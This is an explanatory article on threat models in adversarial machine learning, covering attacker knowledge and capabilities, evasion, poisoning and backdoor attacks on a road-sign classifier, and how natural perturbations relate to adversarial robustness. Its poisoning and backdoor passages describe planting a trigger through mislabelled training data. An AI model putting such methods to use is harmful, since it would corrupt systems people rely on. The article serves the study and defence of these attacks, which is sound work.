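# Threat models in adversarial machine learning: attacker access to models and data, and natural perturbations

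## What is a threat model, and what kinds of access can an attacker have?

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. How well a defence holds against an attacker depends on all three. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks, grew out of computer security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates its beginning to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple filter and still leave it readable. The field grew much larger after 2014, when others found that image-recognition networks fail on pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. People had to look for those failures, but a model can also misread an input because of fog, a dirty lens or a typing mistake, without anyone intending to cause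 an error.

### A road-sign classifier

Suppose a car uses a classifier to read road signs. A camera photographs the road, software crops the picture to the sign, and the classifier assigns the cropped picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as stop, give way or speed limit 50. To build the classifier, the manufacturer collects photographs of signs and pays people to label each one with its correct class. These labelled photographs are the training data, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where xᵢ is a photograph and yᵢ is its label.

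The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often many millions, called its weights, w. The layout of the formula is its architecture. For each photograph, the formula gives every class a score between 0 and 1, and the model outputs the class with the highest score.

The loss, ℓ(y, x, w), measures how wrong the model is on one photograph. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if a stop sign gets a score of 0.9 for "stop", and about 2.3 if it gets 0.1. The average loss over all the photographs is L(D, w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢ, w). Training searches for weights that make this average small, usually with an added penalty for needless complexity in the model.

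The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. A training program repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and find damaging changes to a photograph by computing the gradient for its pixels instead.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

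*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines an attacker by their goal, their knowledge of the system, and their ability to influence it through its data. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026), which studies models that keep learning new tasks, extends this scheme with the goal of harming performance on tasks the model has yet to learn.

An attacker may aim to violate a system's integrity, availability or privacy. An attack on integrity causes an error that suits the attacker while everything else works normally, as when the car mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit. An attack on availability makes the classifier too unreliable to use. An attack on privacy extracts information, such as the training photographs or the weights. Biggio and Roli also classify attacks by whether they affect certain inputs or any input, and by whether they need one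 particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. They use "targeted" for an attack on certain inputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research, uses "targeted" for an attack that needs one particular wrong answer, so the word's meaning depends on the paper.

An attacker may also want to change how a larger system behaves, not just what its classifier outputs. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes a car as a set of states (lane keeping, passing, decelerating, stopped and a few more) and an attacker who wants the car to end up stopped. If the car's program tends to brake for hazards, a fake obstacle in front of the camera is enough. If it tends to drive round them, the attacker has to fake a blockage across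 several lanes. The same error in the same vision model can therefore achieve the attacker's goal in one car but not in the other. The car in this example is idealised, and the result has not been tested on the road.

An attack's success rate means little without a stated threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing success rates across different threat models or goals. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 nominally "black-box" attacks on image classifiers and found that assumptions about the attacker's knowledge varied widely. In one case, they gave an older attack the same resources as a newer one, and the newer paper's claim to outperform it no longer held.

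### Knowledge as a point in a space

Demontis and colleagues write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, κ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, and X is the set of features the model takes as input, which for an image classifier are the pixels. f is the learning algorithm, including the type of model and the function that training minimises, and w is the learned weights. A hat marks a component that the attacker lacks and has to substitute. For example, an attacker with D̂ doesn't have a road-sign classifier's training data and has instead collected their own photographs of road signs, ideally from the same kinds of road.

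White-box access means full knowledge of all four components. Grey-box access means partial knowledge, for example of the architecture or the training data but not the weights. Black-box access means no knowledge of the model's internals. Researchers agree on what white-box access means but use the other two terms inconsistently, as the labels in two closely related papers show.

| Knowledge | Attacker of the road-sign classifier | Demontis and colleagues | Biggio and Roli |
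|---|---|---|---|
| (D, X, f, w) | Has the manufacturer's photographs, the architecture and the weights | White-box | White-box |
| (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | Knows the architecture, collects other photographs and trains a copy | No separate name | Grey-box |
| (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | Knows that the inputs are pixels and guesses the rest | Black-box | Grey-box |
| (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Has to guess the features as well | No separate name | Black-box |

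The attacker who knows only that the inputs are pixels is thus "black-box" in one paper and "grey-box" in the other, though Biggio and Roli co-wrote both. Black-box is the better label, since this attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. The bottom row hardly ever applies to images anyway. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who attacks an image network knows that it takes pixels, and that anyone who knows its task can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on.

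In another case that is important in practice, (D̂, X, f, w), the manufacturer uses a model with public weights but keeps the training photographs private. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies this as grey-box. The missing photographs are a small handicap for an attacker who wants to alter a sign so that the finished model misreads it, because the attacker is trying to increase ℓ(y, x, w), which can be computed without D.

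The tuple also has no entry for query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Demontis and colleagues assume that their black-box attacker lacks it. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) uses "black-box" only for an attacker who can query and "blind" for one who cannot. It is cleaner to treat query access separately, as Suya and colleagues do, and then to specify what each query returns. A service may return a score for every class, scores for the top few, or only the final label. The number of queries matters too. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attackers who cooperate, distinguish no access, a single query, a fixed number of queries and an unlimited number. Somebody who buys the car can hold printed signs in front of its camera all day, and so has practically unlimited queries without access to the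 model's weights.

Other uses are further from the tuple. Choi and colleagues call their attacker "gray-box" because the attacker knows everything about the car's states and little about its models. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of defences against backdoors, use "black-box" for an attacker who puts stickers on real stop signs, hoping that photographs of them end up in the training data. Their label describes how little control the attacker has as much as how little they know. The meaning of "adaptive" also varies. In machine learning, an adaptive attack is usually one designed with knowledge of the defence, but Duddu and colleagues apply the word to attackers who adjust each query based on earlier answers, and assume these attackers already know the defence.

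### Six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker can have against models that classify or predict. NIST plans to revise their taxonomy every year, but the March 2025 edition was still current in early December 2026.

An attacker who controls training data can insert or alter some of the examples. For the road-sign classifier, this could be someone who uploads doctored photographs to a website from which the manufacturer gathers pictures. An attacker who controls the model can change its weights, as when a supplier tampers with a trained classifier before shipping it to the manufacturer. An attacker who controls test data can alter the finished model's inputs. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers caused a sign classifier to fail by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

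The capability that concerns labels is confusingly called "label limit", though it is a restriction that prevents the attacker from controlling the labels. If the manufacturer's own staff label every photograph, an outsider can contribute a doctored picture of a stop sign, but the staff will still label it as a stop sign. Researchers call attacks that work under this restriction "clean-label". A dishonest labelling contractor does not face this restriction and can label stop signs as speed limit signs.

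An attacker who controls source code can change the training program or the libraries it relies on, many of which are open source. For example, a volunteer who maintains the random-number generator in one of these libraries could change how the classifier learns without altering any training photographs. Query access, the last of the six, lets an attacker submit inputs and receive predictions, for instance when the manufacturer offers sign recognition as an online service.

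Different people have these powers. Duddu and colleagues name eight roles in making a model, including the owners of the raw data, the provider who assembles it, the suppliers of code and of pre-trained models, the trainer, and the client who uses the result. Each role brings some capabilities and rules out others. An attacker who uses stickers may have none of these roles. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven kinds of access, one of which, "sensor data access", requires only the ability to manipulate an object in view of the camera.

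### Reading and changing

Five of the six capabilities concern what an attacker can change, and the sixth, query access, yields only outputs. The list omits the power to read the weights or the training data, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as knowledge. They note that it may be crucial for stronger attacks even when the attacker can modify nothing. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lists "read or write permission" among the capabilities. Under either classification, an attacker can have the power to read or the power to change without having the other.

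Suppose the manufacturer uses a classifier with public weights. Anyone can download the weights and test attacks on an exact copy, but editing that copy doesn't affect the car. Now suppose the weights are secret and the manufacturer accepts photographs from the public. A contributor who sends in a few hundred doctored pictures changes the training data, and through it the weights, without having read either. An employee who can replace the weights file in a software update may well be able to both read and change the weights.

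The manufacturer can guard against reading by keeping data and files secret, but to guard against changes it needs to check where they came from and whether anyone has altered them since.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Evasion attacks change the input to a trained model. The attacker starts from a picture x and looks for an adversarial example, a picture x′ that the model misclassifies. Most researchers limit the search by requiring ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed between the pictures. If distance is measured as the largest change to any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, then ε = 8 allows every pixel value to change by up to 8. Demontis and colleagues add bounds on individual pixels, which can confine the change to one region, such as the part of a sign that a sticker would cover. An input designed to cause an error is still an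 adversarial example if the change is large and obvious.

A poisoning attack changes the data a model learns from. The contractor who labels stop signs as speed limits is poisoning the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly and count direct tampering with the weights as "model poisoning".

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Suppose the contractor picks a few hundred pictures of stop signs, adds a small blue square to each and labels them all as speed limits. The trained model may then read ordinary stop signs correctly but read any stop sign with a blue square as a speed limit. Researchers report two figures for such an attack: the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and the accuracy on clean inputs. A manufacturer who tests only on ordinary photographs measures only clean accuracy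 and will probably not notice the backdoor. To use a backdoor planted through data, somebody has to poison the training photographs and later stick a blue square on a real sign. Abad and colleagues note that malicious code or a direct edit of the weights can also plant a backdoor.

### Failures without an attacker

All of this assumes an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude from their taxonomy flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use", such as plain inaccuracy. That is reasonable for a document on security, but it leaves out much of what goes wrong on a road. When snow covers half a stop sign, for example, there is no attacker whose goal or access to the weights could be described. Natural perturbations, which are changes to an input that nobody chose in order to cause an error, therefore need a different kind of description. Wang and colleagues propose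 describing the operating conditions instead of the attacker: the training and test data, how variable the surroundings are, how the sensors behave and what disturbs them, and how severe the consequences of an error would be. For the road-sign classifier, these conditions include how often it snows where the car is driven and how much of a sign the snow tends to hide.

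## How does a natural perturbation differ from an adversarial one?

Snow that covers half a stop sign is a natural perturbation if it fell there, and an attack if somebody packed it on to fool passing cars. The camera may record the same picture either way, in which case the classifier will give the same answer. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, stress that an input is an adversarial example because an attacker supplied it, not because it has some special property.

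Natural perturbations such as snow occur regardless of which pictures the classifier gets wrong, whereas an attacker looks for exactly those pictures. If a classifier misreads one snowy sign in a thousand, snow alone will rarely cause an error. But an attacker who finds that one sign can show it to every car on the road, and the one-in-a-thousand rate then no longer measures the risk.

### Two measures of robustness

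Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define a measure for each risk using the same set E of all inputs that the model gets wrong. Let p be the distribution of clean inputs, such as ordinary photographs of signs, and q a distribution of perturbed inputs, such as the same photographs with a random amount of fog. Ford and colleagues assume that a perturbation never changes the correct label, so a foggy stop sign is still a stop sign.

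- Corruption robustness = P(x ∉ E), for x drawn from q
- Adversarial robustness = P(d(x, E) > ε), for x drawn from p

Here d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly perturbed picture is not an error. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a random clean picture has no error within distance ε.

Testers can easily estimate corruption robustness by sampling a few thousand foggy pictures and counting the model's correct answers. Adversarial robustness is much harder to estimate, because nobody can check every picture within distance ε of a clean one. Testers instead run an attack on each clean picture and count the pictures for which it finds no error. A weak attack misses errors, which makes the model appear more robust than it is.

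*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) contrasts average-case performance on "classifier-agnostic" corruption with worst-case performance on "classifier-tailored" perturbations. The worst case is limited to perturbations within ε of a given clean image, and adversarial robustness is still an average over those images. The measure therefore doesn't account for a stronger attacker who can also choose the starting image.

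Each measure also depends on the tester's choices. A model can have a corruption robustness of 99% in light fog and 60% in snow, because these are different distributions q. Likewise, adversarial robustness is defined only once the tester has chosen ε and a way to measure distance.

### A model that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a simple classifier only has to tell stop signs from speed limit signs. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and answers "stop" if the total exceeds a threshold. The pictures whose total equals the threshold form a flat boundary between the two answers. Suppose also that every clean picture is on the correct side of this boundary, at a distance of 0.233, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared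 changes to the 3,072 numbers.

If the camera adds sensor noise, each number in the picture changes by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many numbers the picture contains. To cause an error, it has to exceed 0.233, or 2.33 standard deviations, which happens about 1% of the time, so the classifier's corruption robustness is 99%.

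An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.25 can move any of these clean pictures straight towards the boundary and cross it after a distance of 0.233, so adversarial robustness is zero.

For an example linear model, Ford and colleagues calculate that a typical noisy picture lies about 5.54 from the clean one, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. The noise can be this much larger and still do little harm because it spreads over 3,072 directions, only one of which leads straight to the decision boundary. If the classifier's weights are all equal in size, the attack changes each pixel value by about 0.004, or roughly one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Real image networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the two measures are closely linked in those too.

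### Five rules for what an attacker may submit

A budget ε is only one way to limit an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of input an attacker might be free to submit and look for a realistic case of each.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A randomly drawn input, with changes that a person cannot detect | None found |
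| Content-preserving perturbation | A randomly drawn input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Someone on a list of banned visitors disguises their face to get past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spammer writes any email that delivers the advertisement |
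| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Only the attackers in the top two rows have to start from a given input. The spammer can write a new email from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Putting stickers on a particular stop sign is a content-preserving change as long as drivers can still recognize it as a stop sign.

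Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, but could not find a compelling example. People who watch a pirated boxing match want to see the fight and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border. The guards at the door want to see a plausible face and have no picture of the undisguised face to compare it with. Many attackers prefer subtle changes, which may go undetected for longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who can't find an invisible change that works can make a visible one or start from a different picture.

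This was a search for examples in 2018, so it does not rule out such a case, but a later study of working systems supports its finding. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make small changes to a model's inputs, and are not limited to small changes anyway. For example, the person with the stickers can alter the sign but cannot directly control the pixel values the camera records.

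Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, stated two reservations about their argument. He considers research on small perturbations useful basic research even when it has no immediate security purpose. He also thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models.

### Pixel distance and what people notice

Researchers still often justify a small budget ε on the grounds that people will not notice small changes, but pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice. If a picture of a sign with a sharp edge between black and white shifts sideways by one pixel, some values along the edge jump from 0 to 255. A person would hardly see the difference, yet the change far exceeds a budget of ε = 8. Pictures at the same pixel distance from an original can also look dramatically different from each other, as in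 a set by Wang and Bovik that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce.

A larger ε does not solve the problem, because it also admits obviously damaged pictures. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely, so a driver who glances at a sign will miss things that an inspector would find.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its designers had built it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it had survived many attempts to break it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit readable, the defence failed on every picture. Drawing a line at a random angle across each picture also produced errors, after a median of six queries and without any knowledge of the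 weights or training data.

### Fallen signs, printed shirts and ordinary rotations

Wind and vandals both knock down stop signs. The manufacturer can estimate the risk from wind by counting how often it blows signs over in a region. That count is little help in estimating the risk from a vandal, who can pick the most dangerous junction and return whenever the council puts the sign back up.

Gilmer and colleagues use the knocked-over sign to question a popular research example, in which an attacker alters a stop sign slightly to make self-driving cars crash. Pushing the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. It may not cause a classification error, since there is no longer an upright sign to read. A car must handle fallen and missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists slight changes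 but misreads ordinary signs more often.

That is a good argument about the design of the whole car, but it applies less well to an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, because a fallen stop sign will not make a car detect a "speed limit 50" sign. However, Gilmer and colleagues point out that such an attacker could simply cover the stop sign with a picture of another sign.

Clothes printed with road signs are a harder case. Gilmer and colleagues found many shops that sell shirts with speed limit signs on them. If somebody wears one because they like it and a car slows down, the perturbation is natural, even though people made and wore the shirt, because none of them meant to cause the error. The same shirt becomes an attack when the wearer stands at the kerb to slow the traffic. In both cases, the classifier may well have identified the printed sign correctly, and the error was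 that the car responded to a sign on a shirt.

An attacker may also submit ordinary inputs unchanged and rely on the model's mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues call this a "test set attack" and compare it to what users did with "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. People with no apparent expertise posted pictures of everyday objects, such as a traffic cone, that the app got wrong.

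The effect of selection is easiest to measure when an attacker searches among ordinary changes for the worst one. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They compared a random choice from this range, the worst of ten random choices, and the worst of 775 combinations of rotation and shift on a grid. They used MNIST and two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained models.

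| Test | Unchanged | One random choice | Worst of 10 random choices | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

All the rotated pictures in each row come from the same range, and only the method of choosing them differs. A tilted camera or a bent signpost could produce any one of them by accident. The models are old and the percentages would be different today, but the reason for the gap is general. Suppose a classifier misreads a stop sign at 5% of fog levels. One random fog level then causes an error 5% of the time. If an attacker can try ten random levels and keep the worst, the chance of an error rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty tries, it is about 92%.

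This search doesn't require the weights. Engstrom and colleagues also tried to find damaging rotations by following the gradient of the loss, as an attacker with the weights could do, but this worked less well than ten random guesses. The loss has many small peaks as the angle changes, and the gradient leads to the nearest one rather than the highest. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that a grid search finds the most damaging rotations and shifts. A much finer grid of 7,500 combinations reduced accuracy only slightly more.

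Training a model to resist small pixel changes did not protect it either. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues found that the grid search cut such a model's accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary model.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model defines a distribution of inputs. If vandals spray the same slogan on signs everywhere, the manufacturer can collect photographs of it, measure corruption robustness on them and add them to the training data, much as it would for snow. This stops working when the attacker adapts the graffiti to the current model's errors, because there is then no fixed distribution to sample from. Evtimov and colleagues report that defenders struggle to tell whether a strange input is an attack or a new but genuine phenomenon.

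### How researchers measure natural perturbations

To measure corruption robustness, a tester needs pictures from some distribution q, and the easiest way to get them is to damage existing test pictures by computer. The best-known test, ImageNet-C by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet's test photographs at five strengths. This way, the tester knows the correct labels in advance and controls the severity.

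ImageNet-C has become less informative over time. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that recent models learn from enormous collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and compressed ones. A good score may therefore reflect familiarity with these distortions rather than an ability to handle unexpected ones. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with unrelated image patches.

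Other tests use unaltered photographs that are hard to recognise. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain deliberately chosen difficult examples, and ObjectNet varies viewpoints and backgrounds. The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", which is misleading when the test is applied to a new model. The pictures were fixed in advance, without regard to that model's errors, so they are just a hard distribution for it.

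Researchers also collect new test data. ImageNet-V2 is a second set of test photographs for the same classes, used to check whether a model is overfitted to the original test set. Physical recapture takes more work, because known pictures must be displayed or printed and then photographed again under different conditions. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used recaptures to check how well computer-generated image damage predicts real failures. Their data covered 54 conditions for pictures on a screen and 162 for printed pictures.

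For each of 44 classifiers, researchers ranked the pictures by how badly the classifier performed on synthetically damaged versions of them. Under mild recapture conditions, the riskiest 20% of pictures contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. A random 20% would contain about 20% of the failures, and the riskiest 20% according to the classifier's confidence on the clean pictures contained 58% of the failures on screens and 36% of those on prints. Synthetic tests thus help to decide which pictures to test physically, but they don't replace physical tests, since more than half of the failures on prints were outside the riskiest 20%.

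For language models, the equivalents of fog and blur are typing errors, missing punctuation, odd spacing and changes in wording. Testers usually generate these by computer as well.

### How current models score

*DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an image model from Meta, compares leading image models on several of these tests. The figures are percentage accuracies, except for ImageNet-C, which uses an error score where lower is better.

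| Model | Ordinary ImageNet test | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

The four models are within two points of each other on the ordinary test but much further apart on some of the other tests. DINOv3 performs best on synthetically damaged images and PEcore on hard photographs, so no single ranking by robustness holds across the tests. All four lose about seven or eight points on ImageNet-V2, whose images are not deliberately damaged.

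The best models now match or beat the best people on the artificial distortions of LAION-C. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 human participants, who saw each picture for two and a half seconds. The best model was far ahead when patches or shapes covered part of the picture, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that redraws the picture as bent vertical lines. Performance varies a great deal by distortion. One large model scored 99.8% on clean pictures, 88.2% when a checkerboard pattern altered the brightness, and 24.6% when patches covered the object. After training on the same distortions, it scored 67.4% with the patches, so the patched pictures still contained much of the information it needed.

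It is hard to judge by eye which kinds of damage to a picture will most harm a model's ability to answer questions about it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 133 kinds and strengths of damage to the pictures in a multiple-choice test. Across nine openly available models, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1, even though the darkening looks more severe.

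Their results also show how far the average can be from the worst case. Averages calculated from Saxena and colleagues' figures show that the nine models each lost only about 2 to 3.5 points across all 133 settings. On its worst setting, each lost between 26 and 34 points. The largest losses came from resampling the picture at a higher resolution and from warping it. These worst cases use one setting for the whole test, and an attacker who could pick the worst setting for each picture would do at least as much damage.

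Larger commercial models start with higher accuracy but lose about as much of it when images are noisy. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that handle several kinds of input, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Heavy image noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the six proprietary models and 11.3 for the eight open ones. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as compression and changes in brightness or contrast. The models were generally not robust, and the edits also reduced accuracy in applications built on them.

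Typing errors still affect strong language models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes in spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as openly available models, and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, had the largest drops. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), the later GPT-5.4 answered 90.8% of clean questions correctly in its standard mode and almost as many in its "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before it answers. Keyboard typos lowered the thinking mode's accuracy by 14.7 points on average, a larger drop than for any other leading system in the comparison. The samples were small, at 100 questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. Accuracy fell most on arithmetic word problems and least on yes-or-no questions about a passage.

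The kind of mistake in the text affects accuracy as much as the choice of model does. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants from a short request. Writing everything in lower case had no measurable effect on the reasonably accurate models, and missing punctuation had almost none. Typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 25.9 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy on clean text did not predict these losses. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored highest on clean text but lost 11.7 points when typos were added.

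## Does a model that withstands noise also withstand an attacker?

Corruption robustness is much easier to measure than adversarial robustness, but can only partly substitute for it. If a model makes errors on images with random noise, there are almost always very small changes to clean images that cause errors too. A low error rate in noise is much weaker evidence that an attacker will fail. Neither measurement predicts well how a model will handle fog or unfamiliar streets.

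### From an error rate to a distance

The linear classifier in the previous section had a known distance to its decision boundary, which determined its error rate in noise. Ford and colleagues do the reverse and calculate the distance from the error rate.

Take a clean picture x₀ that a linear model classifies correctly, at distance d from the boundary. Gaussian noise is the bell-curve noise of that example, with standard deviation σ for each number in the picture. The part that points straight at the boundary is a weighted sum of these independent amounts, with squared weights that add up to 1, so its standard deviation is also σ. The model makes an error when this part exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t, the error rate μ and the distance d are related by

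μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For μ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so σ = 0.1 gives the earlier distance of 0.23. The formula does not include the picture's size, but the same noise typically moves a larger picture further. The noise adds an independent amount with an average square of σ² to each of the picture's n numbers, so its typical length is σ√n. With three numbers per picture, that would be 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. With 3,072 numbers, it is 5.54. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the same noise moves it by about 39, or about 167 times the distance to the nearest error.

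Nearly all noisy copies of a picture lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around it, and the boundary is a plane that cuts a cap off this sphere. On an ordinary globe, a plane that cuts off 1% of the surface passes 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the surface is close to the equator, whichever direction one chooses as north, so a plane that cuts off 1% passes only about 4% of the way from the centre to the pole.

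The distance to the nearest error also grows slowly as the error rate falls. With σ = 0.1, it is 0.23 for an error rate of 1%, 0.31 for 0.1%, and 0.48 for one in a million, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only about doubles the distance. On ImageNet, people can barely see a change to a picture when the distance is less than 5. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very strong noise (σ = 0.6), a linear model would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep its nearest error that far away.

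### A bound for every model

This formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks don't have. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry, covers error sets of any shape.

Isoperimetric problems ask which shape encloses a given amount with the least edge. Somebody who wants to fence off a fixed area of flat ground with as little fence as possible should choose a circle. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability, and the best shape is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose we widen the error set E by a margin ε, so that it takes in every picture within ε of an error. Among all error sets that contain the same share μ of the noisy pictures, a half-space gains the least from this widening. For a noisy copy x of the clean picture,

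P(d(x, E) ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

Let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. At ε = ε* the left-hand side is one half. Since Φ(0) is also one half, the expression inside Φ cannot be greater than zero there, which gives

ε* ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ), for any μ below one half.

The right-hand side is the distance from the linear case. So if a model, linear or not, gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy pictures lie within a distance of 0.23 of a picture it gets wrong.

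However, most attackers start from a clean picture, and the theorem does not cover clean pictures. A model could be right about everything within a distance of 5.71 from a clean picture x₀ and wrong about everything beyond. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, it would get about 1% of noisy copies wrong. A typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but x₀ itself would be 5.71 from one. No real classifier behaves this way, but the example shows that extending the theorem's conclusion to clean pictures requires evidence about real networks.

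The inequality also gives only an upper bound on the distance, so it can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe. Suppose a model's only errors are in a tiny patch at a distance of 0.01 from the clean picture. Random noise will practically never land in the patch, so the measured error rate will be zero, but an attacker who finds the patch can cause an error with a change of only 0.01.

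The theorem does imply the converse: a model that resists attacks on noisy pictures must be almost perfect in the noise itself. If the noise has σ = 0.1 and a model's typical noisy picture is at least 0.5 from any error, then the error rate in that noise is at most Φ(−5), or about three in ten million.

### How closely real networks follow the formula

For each test picture, Ford and colleagues looked for the noise level at which a network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest picture to the clean one that the network got wrong, using projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back if it goes past the allowed distance. In a linear model, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times the noise level. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance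 was close to that prediction, so Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples need no special explanation beyond the errors networks make on noisy pictures.

The formula's predicted distance to an error matches the distance found by an attack well on average, but the match can be poor for a single picture. In one case, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong answer found a different error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

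Ford and colleagues also attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture. For all five networks, the median distance from these copies to an error was close to the maximum that the theorem allows. Moving errors much further away would therefore require the networks to make fewer errors in noise.

On CIFAR-10, noise training, which adds random noise to the training pictures, and adversarial training, which adds changes found by attacking the model, both increased the noise level a model could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained network also departed furthest from the linear prediction, with errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

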